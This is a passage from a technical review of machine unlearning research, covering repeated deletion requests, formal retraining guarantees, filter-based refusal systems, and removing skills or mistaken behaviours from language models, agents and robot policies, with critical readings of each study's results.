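The vectors can still conflict when the method combines them. Suppose three requests have entries of 0.06, 0.05 and −0.05 for the same weight. Their average is 0.02, so the third request cancels much of the change that the first two need. CATA keeps only the largest entries in each vector, then uses their signs to suppress changes that would undo earlier removals. For example, a rule that followed the majority sign would ignore −0.05 and average the other two entries to get 0.055. NegMerge also compares signs, but across training runs for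 a single request.

In one test, a CLIP model had to forget ten ImageNet classes in ten separate requests. *CATA* reports that accuracy on the retained classes stayed relatively stable, and that plain averaging was not enough for stable repeated unlearning. Besides being vulnerable to sign conflicts, averaging reduces each of the ten vectors to a tenth of its original strength, so part of CATA's advantage may come from avoiding this dilution.

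The method also creates a privacy risk. The developer has to keep the original model to compute the next vector, and that model still contains everything people have asked to delete. The stored vectors also hold information about the deleted material, since adding one back to the weights would strengthen the model's knowledge of it.

### What a formal guarantee requires

None of these methods guarantees that the result is close to a retrained model. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a model that learns tasks one after another and receives deletion requests along the way. When the model learns a new task, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w − w′‖² keeps its new weights, w, close to its previous ones, w′. This protects older tasks, but it can also preserve traces of tasks that someone later asks to delete.

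Their simplest method relies on later training to wear away those traces, then adds random noise to the published weights to hide what remains. They prove that, before the noise, the distance between the model's weights and those of a retrained model is at most

(L/λ) × Σρᵏ, where ρ = λ/(λ + μ)

The sum has one term for each deleted task, and k is the number of retained tasks that the model has learned since then. L is a limit on how steep the loss can be, and μ is a lower limit on its curvature.

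Suppose L and μ are both 1. Raising λ from 1 to 9 holds the weights in place more firmly. For a deleted task followed by ten retained ones, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.039, so removal requires about 40 times as much noise, which worsens performance on the retained tasks. For the most recent task, the bound falls from 1 to 0.11, because the weights moved less while the model learned it. The best λ for preserving old tasks may therefore differ from the best λ for removing them.

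The proof assumes that the loss has bounded slope and curvature, that the weights stay in a bounded region around their starting point, and that λ is large enough to outweigh any negative curvature. If μ is negative, ρ is greater than 1 and the bound grows with each later task instead of shrinking. These results are upper bounds for one way of learning successive tasks, so they don't prove that every method must trade retention against forgetting.

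Hu and colleagues also developed a more accurate method that stores curvature information for each task and corrects the weights directly. They tested it on 30 tasks made from CIFAR-100, training only the last three layers of an image classifier. They tried two sequences of requests that eventually deleted the same tasks. In the first, each request covered only tasks learned since the previous request. In the second, requests also covered older tasks, and with one version of the method, the final model was about twice as far from the retrained model as in the first. Real deletion requests are unlikely to follow the order in which a model learned the data.

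### Four requests to a model that sees images

*MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated removal on models that answer questions about images. The benchmark covers 127 well-known subjects, with 5,105 images and 15,414 question-and-answer pairs. The data is divided into four removal requests, each with its own retain set. The first request removes animals and planets and keeps plants. Later requests remove buildings, companies, films and people, among other subjects, and keep certain cartoons, classic films and television series.

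The table tracks GradDiff on LLaVA-7B. TruthfulQA is a separate set of misleading questions that tests whether a model answers truthfully. The refusal score measures how well the model declines questions about animals and planets.

| After request | TruthfulQA | Refusals, animals and planets | Correct answers, plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.330 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.115 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
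| 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The first removal seemed harmless on TruthfulQA, where the model had scored about 0.5 before unlearning. But the model had already lost most of its knowledge of plants, which Li and colleagues tested using only questions it had originally answered correctly. After two more requests, its TruthfulQA score was almost zero too.

The refusal score fell because, after repeated removals, the model produced repetitive nonsense, which scores zero for refusal. The drop doesn't mean that the model recovered what it had unlearned about animals, so this failure differs from the relapse that Adhikari and colleagues observed.

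A single removal can also damage knowledge that later requests are supposed to preserve. Li and colleagues removed animals and planets from Qwen3-VL-4B, then tested it on all four retain sets:

| Model | Plants | Cartoons | Classic films | Television series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| GradDiff | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

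The biggest drop was for plants, the subject closest to the animals, even though GradDiff also trains on retained data. The damage to unrelated subjects was smaller but still substantial.

Li and colleagues argue that these models are especially vulnerable because unlearning disrupts the connection between images and language. After unlearning, the average internal representations of images and text were 5% to 9% further apart. Performance also collapsed when they updated only the language part of LLaVA-7B, and fell sharply when they updated only the vision part. But the text-only models in Wuerkaixi and colleagues' tests collapsed as well, so damage to this connection can't be the whole explanation.

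### Sending requests to separate adapters

Li and colleagues' method, LUMoE, keeps the original model frozen. For each removal request, it trains a low-rank adapter to refuse questions about the subjects to be forgotten. A second model, the router, identifies each question's subject from a list. If the subject belongs to a removal request, LUMoE applies that request's adapter. Otherwise, the original model answers.

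Each adapter is trained separately, so a new request can't damage the results of earlier ones. On LLaVA-7B, refusal scores stayed between 0.95 and 1.00 through all four requests, and scores on retained subjects stayed between 0.88 and 0.94. TruthfulQA accuracy fell only from 41.25% to 40.75% (the GradDiff table uses a different scale). When Li and colleagues instead trained a single model, without a router, to refuse successive groups of subjects, its score on plants fell from 0.51 after the first request to 0.27 after the fourth.

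The refusal scores favour LUMoE because it trains models to refuse and the other methods in the comparison don't. A model that has forgotten an animal and makes up a plausible answer scores zero. LUMoE's advantage on retained subjects is more convincing, but it depends on the router. Li and colleagues used GLM-4V-Plus, a large commercial model, as the router. With two smaller open models, the score on retained cartoons fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with one and 0.73 with the other.

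Deleting one of LUMoE's adapters restores access to the forgotten subject, the opposite of what happens with the task adapters in the previous section. Anyone who obtains the original weights can ask about the subject directly, so by the retraining standard LUMoE filters it rather than unlearning it.

### Refusing without further training

*CURaTE* extends filtering by doing all its training before any request arrives. It trains a small model to turn questions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the questions have the same meaning. The training data includes paraphrases, which should match, and similarly worded questions with different meanings, which should not.

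To process a removal request, the system stores the request's embedding. It then compares each user's question with every stored embedding and refuses to answer if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold. It needs no retain set and never changes the language model. In a test with ten rounds of requests, processing a round took 0.04 seconds, compared with 179 to 328 seconds for methods that trained the language model. Checking each user's question added 0.01 seconds.

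The table compares it with GradDiff on Llama-2-7B after each of three rounds of TOFU requests. Scores measure overlap with the correct answers.

| Model | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 → 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.97 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| GradDiff | 0.24 → 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.42 → 0.00 → 0.00 |
| CURaTE | 0.05 → 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.97 → 0.97 → 0.96 |

The filter is weakest on questions that closely resemble a removal request but should still be answered. In a test based on TruthfulQA, the score on such questions was 0.59 after three rounds, compared with 0.70 for the original model. Across four benchmarks, the filter refused 93% of the questions it should have, and about 10% of its refusals were mistakes.

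Those mistakes could also accumulate, because each new request adds another chance of a false match. Suppose every stored request had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly blocking a given question, independently of the others. Ten requests would block about 0.01% of harmless questions, but 100,000 requests would block about 63%. The ten rounds of tests showed no such decline in performance, but *CURaTE* acknowledges that a real service might receive thousands or millions of requests.

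## Removing skills from language models, agents and robots

Most removal requests so far have covered facts, people or image classes. A developer may instead want a model to lose a skill, such as writing code, or a habit, such as a robot picking up the wrong cup. None of the five experiments below includes a model retrained without the unwanted skill or habit, so they test suppression rather than unlearning in the strict sense.

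### Coding and mathematics

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget how to write code but keep its grade-school mathematics skills. They chose mathematics because Li, Sun and Weng had found that the two skills activate overlapping neurons.

Xie and colleagues built the forget set from the model's own solutions to problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They searched for instructions that made the solutions correct and varied. This produced 1,009 solutions, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original data. The retain set was the training portion of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

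The method trains low-rank adapters and adds or subtracts them, much like task vectors. It subtracts an adapter trained on code, adds one trained on mathematics, then subtracts a second, weaker coding adapter. The table shows the share of test problems solved after each step. MBPP+ checks each program with 35 times as many test cases as MBPP.

| Step | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 55.3% | 74.37% |
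| Subtract first coding adapter | 5.3% | 4.5% | 59.59% |
| Add mathematics adapter | 10.6% | 8.5% | 68.23% |
| Subtract second coding adapter | 0.3% | 0.0% | 65.05% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the method forgets coding "without sacrificing performance on unrelated skills", but their mathematics results don't support this. The GSM8K score fell by 9.3 points, or about an eighth. That is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. RMU kept the mathematics score at 74.6%, but the model could still solve 20.6% of the MBPP problems. Subtracting a single adapter trained on existing code gave almost the same result as the full method (1.9% on MBPP and 65.2% on GSM8K), so generating the forget set and repeating the subtraction made little difference here.

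Two of the intermediate results suggest that the skills share something. Subtracting the first coding adapter lowered the mathematics score by 15 points, and training on mathematics alone then doubled the coding score. But the experiment doesn't include a skill thought to use different neurons, such as translation, so it can't show how much of the damage the overlap causes. A subtraction this strong might damage any skill by the same amount, and the mathematics training might have restored something general, such as the habit of following instructions. The experiment does show that a method can suppress one skill almost completely while keeping most of another, even when their neurons overlap.

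Xie and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of adapter barely overlap. They compare the eight strongest output directions of each and report an average similarity of 0.04, on a scale they describe as running from 0 to 1. But by their formula, two identical sets of eight directions would score only 0.35, and random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.016. The overlap is small but greater than chance, and its small size didn't prevent the 15-point loss.

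In a second model, Mistral-7B, the method cut the MBPP score from 52.6% to zero while the GSM8K score rose from 37.6% to 44.1%. The rise shows a weakness in the test, because the retain adapter is trained on GSM8K's own training problems and the final score therefore combines mathematics the model kept with mathematics it has just learned. Testing on problems from another source would help separate the two.

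A finer test removed Llama's ability to pick out people's names in a text while keeping its ability to find organisations, concepts, places and dates. The score for people, which accounts for both missed and mistaken names, fell from 0.54 to 0.14, while the other four scores rose slightly or stayed about level. This took three rounds because each adapter that restored the other categories also revived the ability to find people's names. The third adapter raised the score for people from 0.03 to 0.32 before a final subtraction lowered it again.

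### Reasoning about images

A model can leave a forgotten fact out of its final answer but still reveal it in its written reasoning. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests for this leakage and for damage to reasoning. Its questions cover 653 people, 500 of them invented, using written profiles and pictures.

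Their reasoning-retention score relies on a second AI model as judge. The judge reads each piece of reasoning three times and decides whether it is logical, relies only on the profile and picture, and supports the answer. The score is the share of the N pieces that pass at least two of the three readings:

(1/N) × Σ 1[v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 2]

Each v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The rule against outside knowledge keeps the judge from crediting invented facts, but it also makes the judge fail reasoning that uses correct outside knowledge.

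All the methods that changed the model's weights lowered this score on every part of the benchmark, including questions about people the model was supposed to remember. The damage was severe with R²MU, which was designed for text-only reasoning models and disturbs the model's internal states as it reasons. The model often repeated words such as "wait" instead of continuing its argument. Li and colleagues say that weight changes "inevitably" disturb reasoning, but tests of a few methods on one model can't establish that.

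Their own method, R-MUSE, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal state as it answers. It finds two kinds of direction in advance:

- **The unlearning direction,** v, points from the states in which the model recalls forgotten facts to those in which it refuses. It covers both the reasoning and the answer.
- **The reasoning directions** distinguish working through a problem step by step from answering it directly. The method calculates them from retained questions and combines them into a projector, P.

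It then removes from the unlearning direction whatever lies along the reasoning directions:

v′ = (I − P)v

Adding v′ to a state would leave the part that supports reasoning unchanged.

R-MUSE instead rotates the state towards v′. The rotation keeps the state's length fixed, so it shrinks everything perpendicular to v′, including the part that supports reasoning. If the state starts perpendicular to v′, rotating it halfway leaves 71% of the reasoning part, and rotating it fully leaves none. R-MUSE is meant to preserve this part, but Li and colleagues prove that the rotation can never enlarge it, which doesn't rule out shrinking it.

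A second safeguard may therefore matter more. Before steering, R-MUSE measures how much of the model's state for a question lies along the reasoning directions, and it doesn't steer if the share is 0.85 or more. When Li and colleagues removed both the projection and this check, accuracy on questions about retained people fell from 54.0% to 34.0%, and the reasoning score fell noticeably. They didn't remove the two separately, so the projection's own contribution is unknown.

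With both safeguards, the overall results were good. When Qwen-2.5-VL-7B had to forget 5% of the profiles, its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 32.5% on forgotten people and only from 54.1% to 54.0% on retained ones. The leakage score, which averages the rates of explicit and implied disclosure, fell from 82.4% to 48.2%. This is still high, but every other method scored at least 66%. Like LUMoE, R-MUSE is closer to a filter than to unlearning, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

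### Agents and their action sequences

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) consider an agent that has learned to put an alarm clock on a desk. Someone had inserted an extra step, running a microwave, into the recording it learned from. The developer can't ban running the microwave, because other tasks need it. The agent has to forget that sequence of actions, or trajectory, and still complete the task some other way.

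Shi and Wang therefore measure success on both the target tasks, whose recorded trajectories the agent must forget, and the other tasks. They also measure how often the agent repeats a forgotten trajectory exactly, and have another language model rate how similar the agent's trajectory is to the forgotten one.

Their method, GiRPO, adapts GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each task, GRPO samples several attempts and reinforces those with above-average rewards. GiRPO adds the unwanted trajectory as a fake attempt, with a reward slightly below the worst real one. Suppose four real attempts each earn 10 and the fake one gets 9.9. Ordinary GRPO would calculate the average and spread from all five, giving each real attempt a score of +0.5 and the fake one −2. It would then reinforce the real attempts only because the fake one lowered the average. GiRPO calculates the average and spread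 from the real attempts alone, so they score 0, and it limits the fake attempt's penalty, to −0.1 in this example.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The target tasks were the 650 that involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. Gradient ascent and NPO both included a retain loss on other tasks.

| Method | Success, cleaning tasks | Exact repeats | Similarity | Success, other tasks |
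|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 33.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 76.6% |
| NPO | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 85.6% |
| NPO with GRPO | 82.5% | 12.2% | 67.4% | 89.0% |
| GiRPO | 88.4% | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.5% |

Gradient ascent and NPO made the agent forget the trajectories by making it unable to clean anything. GiRPO nearly eliminated exact repeats of the trajectories while preserving most of the agent's cleaning skill. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, GiRPO reduced exact repeats from 19.4% to 3.9%, while the success rate rose from 68.1% to 76.2% on the target tasks and from 63.6% to 66.6% on the others.

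Those gains partly reflect extra practice, because GiRPO keeps training the agent to complete tasks. Ordinary GRPO, trained only on the other tasks without having to forget anything, reached 90.6% on them in ALFWorld and 67.3% in WebShop. GiRPO scored about two points lower in ALFWorld and one point lower in WebShop.

Shi and Wang also report scores for each kind of task after two versions of NPO. The first used trajectories from other tasks as retain data, and the second used alternative ways of doing the cleaning tasks.

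| Task | Original | NPO, other tasks retained | NPO, alternative cleaning routes retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning (target) | 91.5% | 1.2% | 87.9% |
| Heating | 91.1% | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| Cooling | 83.7% | 77.3% | 63.6% |
| Placing one object | 96.1% | 95.8% | 92.5% |
| Placing two objects | 83.9% | 82.7% | 73.4% |
| Examining an object in light | 74.4% | 69.8% | 70.5% |

In the first version, the average fell by only 1.7 points, but cooling fell by 6.4. The second version protected cleaning but did far more damage to cooling, which its retain data didn't cover. The paper doesn't break down GiRPO's results by task, so the good average could hide a similar loss.

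The exact-match test also makes forgetting look more complete than it is. In one of Shi and Wang's examples, the agent originally fetched the alarm clock from a dresser in four steps. After unlearning, it first opened an empty drawer, then took the same four steps. This doesn't count as a repeat, even though any unwanted action among those four steps would still have happened. The similarity score of 60.5% suggests many of the new routes resemble the old ones. A better test for the microwave example would count how often the unwanted action occurs.

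Shi and Wang report that the effect of forgetting a trajectory depends on whether it succeeded. On cleaning tasks, the success rate fell from 100% to 92.9% after the agent forgot successful attempts, and rose from 0% to 40% after it forgot failed ones. Forgetting a mistake may well help, but the starting rates are 100% and 0% because the recorded attempts were sorted by outcome. Part of both changes would probably have appeared if the original agent had tried again.

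### Editing a robot's vision, language and actions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from a camera image and a written instruction. In OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, a vision encoder processes the image, a projector converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model outputs the robot's movements as tokens. If the robot picks up a red cup when asked for a blue one, the fault could lie in any of these three parts.

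Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, edit the parts one after another, using low-rank adapters. The first stage weakens the visual trigger for the unwanted action, the second breaks its link to the instruction, and the third changes the upper layers of the language model, which choose the movement. Within the vision encoder and the projector, the method picks the layers with the highest values of

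(‖g‖/‖θ‖) × (1 − cos φ)

Here θ is the layer's weights, g is the forget gradient and φ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. The published formula also has an exponent, set to 1, and a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If two layers both have a relative forget gradient of 0.1, the one with cos φ = 0 scores 0.10 and the one with cos φ = 0.8 scores 0.02, because forgetting there would do more harm. In the language model, the method instead picks layers whose forget gradient is large compared with their retain gradient.

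Each stage combines the forgetting and retaining gradients using PCGrad. Another loss keeps the model's visual features close to the original on retained examples and on "boundary" examples, which resemble the forgotten ones but should not be forgotten. If the language model still hasn't forgotten enough, the method edits more of its layers.

On recordings of real robots from the Open X-Embodiment collection, the edited policy completed 78% of its tasks, compared with 74% after NPO and 40% after gradient ascent. It broke a safety rule in 5% of the safety tests, compared with 8% after NPO. But its accuracy at predicting the correct movements on retained examples fell by 21 percentage points, a large drop, though the smallest of any method tested. Ranjan and Polyzou don't report the original policy's task success, so we can't tell how much the editing reduced it.

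They also edited different combinations of parts:

| Parts edited | Drop in accuracy, forgotten | Drop in accuracy, retained | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 80 points | 27 points | 65% |
| Projector | 75 points | 22 points | 75% |
| Language model | 85 points | 23 points | 74% |
| Projector and language model | 86 points | 22 points | 77% |
| All three | 88 points | 21 points | 78% |
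| All three, no retain protection | 93 points | 30 points | 64% |

Ranjan and Polyzou conclude that the method needs to edit the vision encoder, the projector and the language model. There is good evidence for editing both the projector and the language model. Adding the vision encoder improved each result by only one or two points, which could be chance, since task success typically varied by one to three points between runs. The retain protection made a much larger difference. Without it, retained accuracy fell by 18 points even at the gentlest learning rate they tried, which weakened forgetting to 79 points.

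### Removing a robot's mistakes

Robots sometimes close their gripper on empty air, then carry on as if they were holding something. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call this mistake state hallucination and treat it as the behaviour to unlearn.

They look for the mistake inside the policy with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal state as a short list of active features. Theirs has 4,096 possible features, of which at most 100 are active at a time. They compare attempts that fail with a hallucination, attempts that fail without one and attempts that succeed. They then pick the five features most closely linked to hallucination and the five most closely linked to success, each tied to a region of the image such as the gripper. Further training, again through low-rank adapters,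 minimises

average of z² over the hallucination features − λ × average of z over the success features

where z is a feature's activity.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues' method cut the share of OpenVLA's attempts with a hallucination from 70% to 44% and raised its success rate from 26% to 58%. For π0.5, another robot policy, it cut hallucinations from 40% to 23% and raised success from 42% to 54%. Gradient ascent on the failed attempts cut success to 0% and 5%, but this baseline, as they describe it, had no retain loss, so the comparison is weak. Across 50 attempts with a physical robot arm, their method raised the rate of success without hallucination by an average of 20 points.

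The method turned 40% of failed attempts into successes and preserved 89% of what the policies had done correctly before, averaged over completed tasks and individual steps such as grasping. A policy can therefore succeed much more often overall and still fail at some things it used to do. Removing the term that strengthens the success features lowered overall success by only one point, from 56.2% to 55.2%, so most of the improvement seems to come from suppressing the mistake.

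### Skills left out of the tests

Removal harms other abilities more in some of these settings than in others, partly because the targets differ. Coding is a useful ability that may share structure with mathematics, which got worse when coding was removed. A robot's false belief that it is holding a cup causes failures, so removing it can improve the remaining behaviour. Success at correcting mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a developer can remove a real skill with as little harm to other abilities.

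Each experiment also tested only a narrow set of other skills.

| Experiment | Removed | Other skills tested | Examples of skills not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, coding | Python programming | Grade-school mathematics | Translation, writing, factual knowledge |
| Li and colleagues | Facts about people | Questions and reasoning about other people's profiles and pictures | Mathematics, coding, reading charts |
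| Shi and Wang | Particular action sequences | Other household or shopping tasks | Conversation, coding, browsing other websites |
| Ranjan and Polyzou | Unwanted responses to instructions | Robot tasks, reported as an average | Long tasks, work on a physical robot |
| Lee and colleagues | Acting on a false belief about an object | Picking up and placing objects | Pushing, pouring, using tools |

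The largest gap is that the experiments on agents and robots measure only actions. Shi and Wang's agents are language models that could also answer questions and write code, and OpenVLA contains a language model trained on ordinary text. An update could leave performance on household chores intact and still damage other skills that depend on the same weights.
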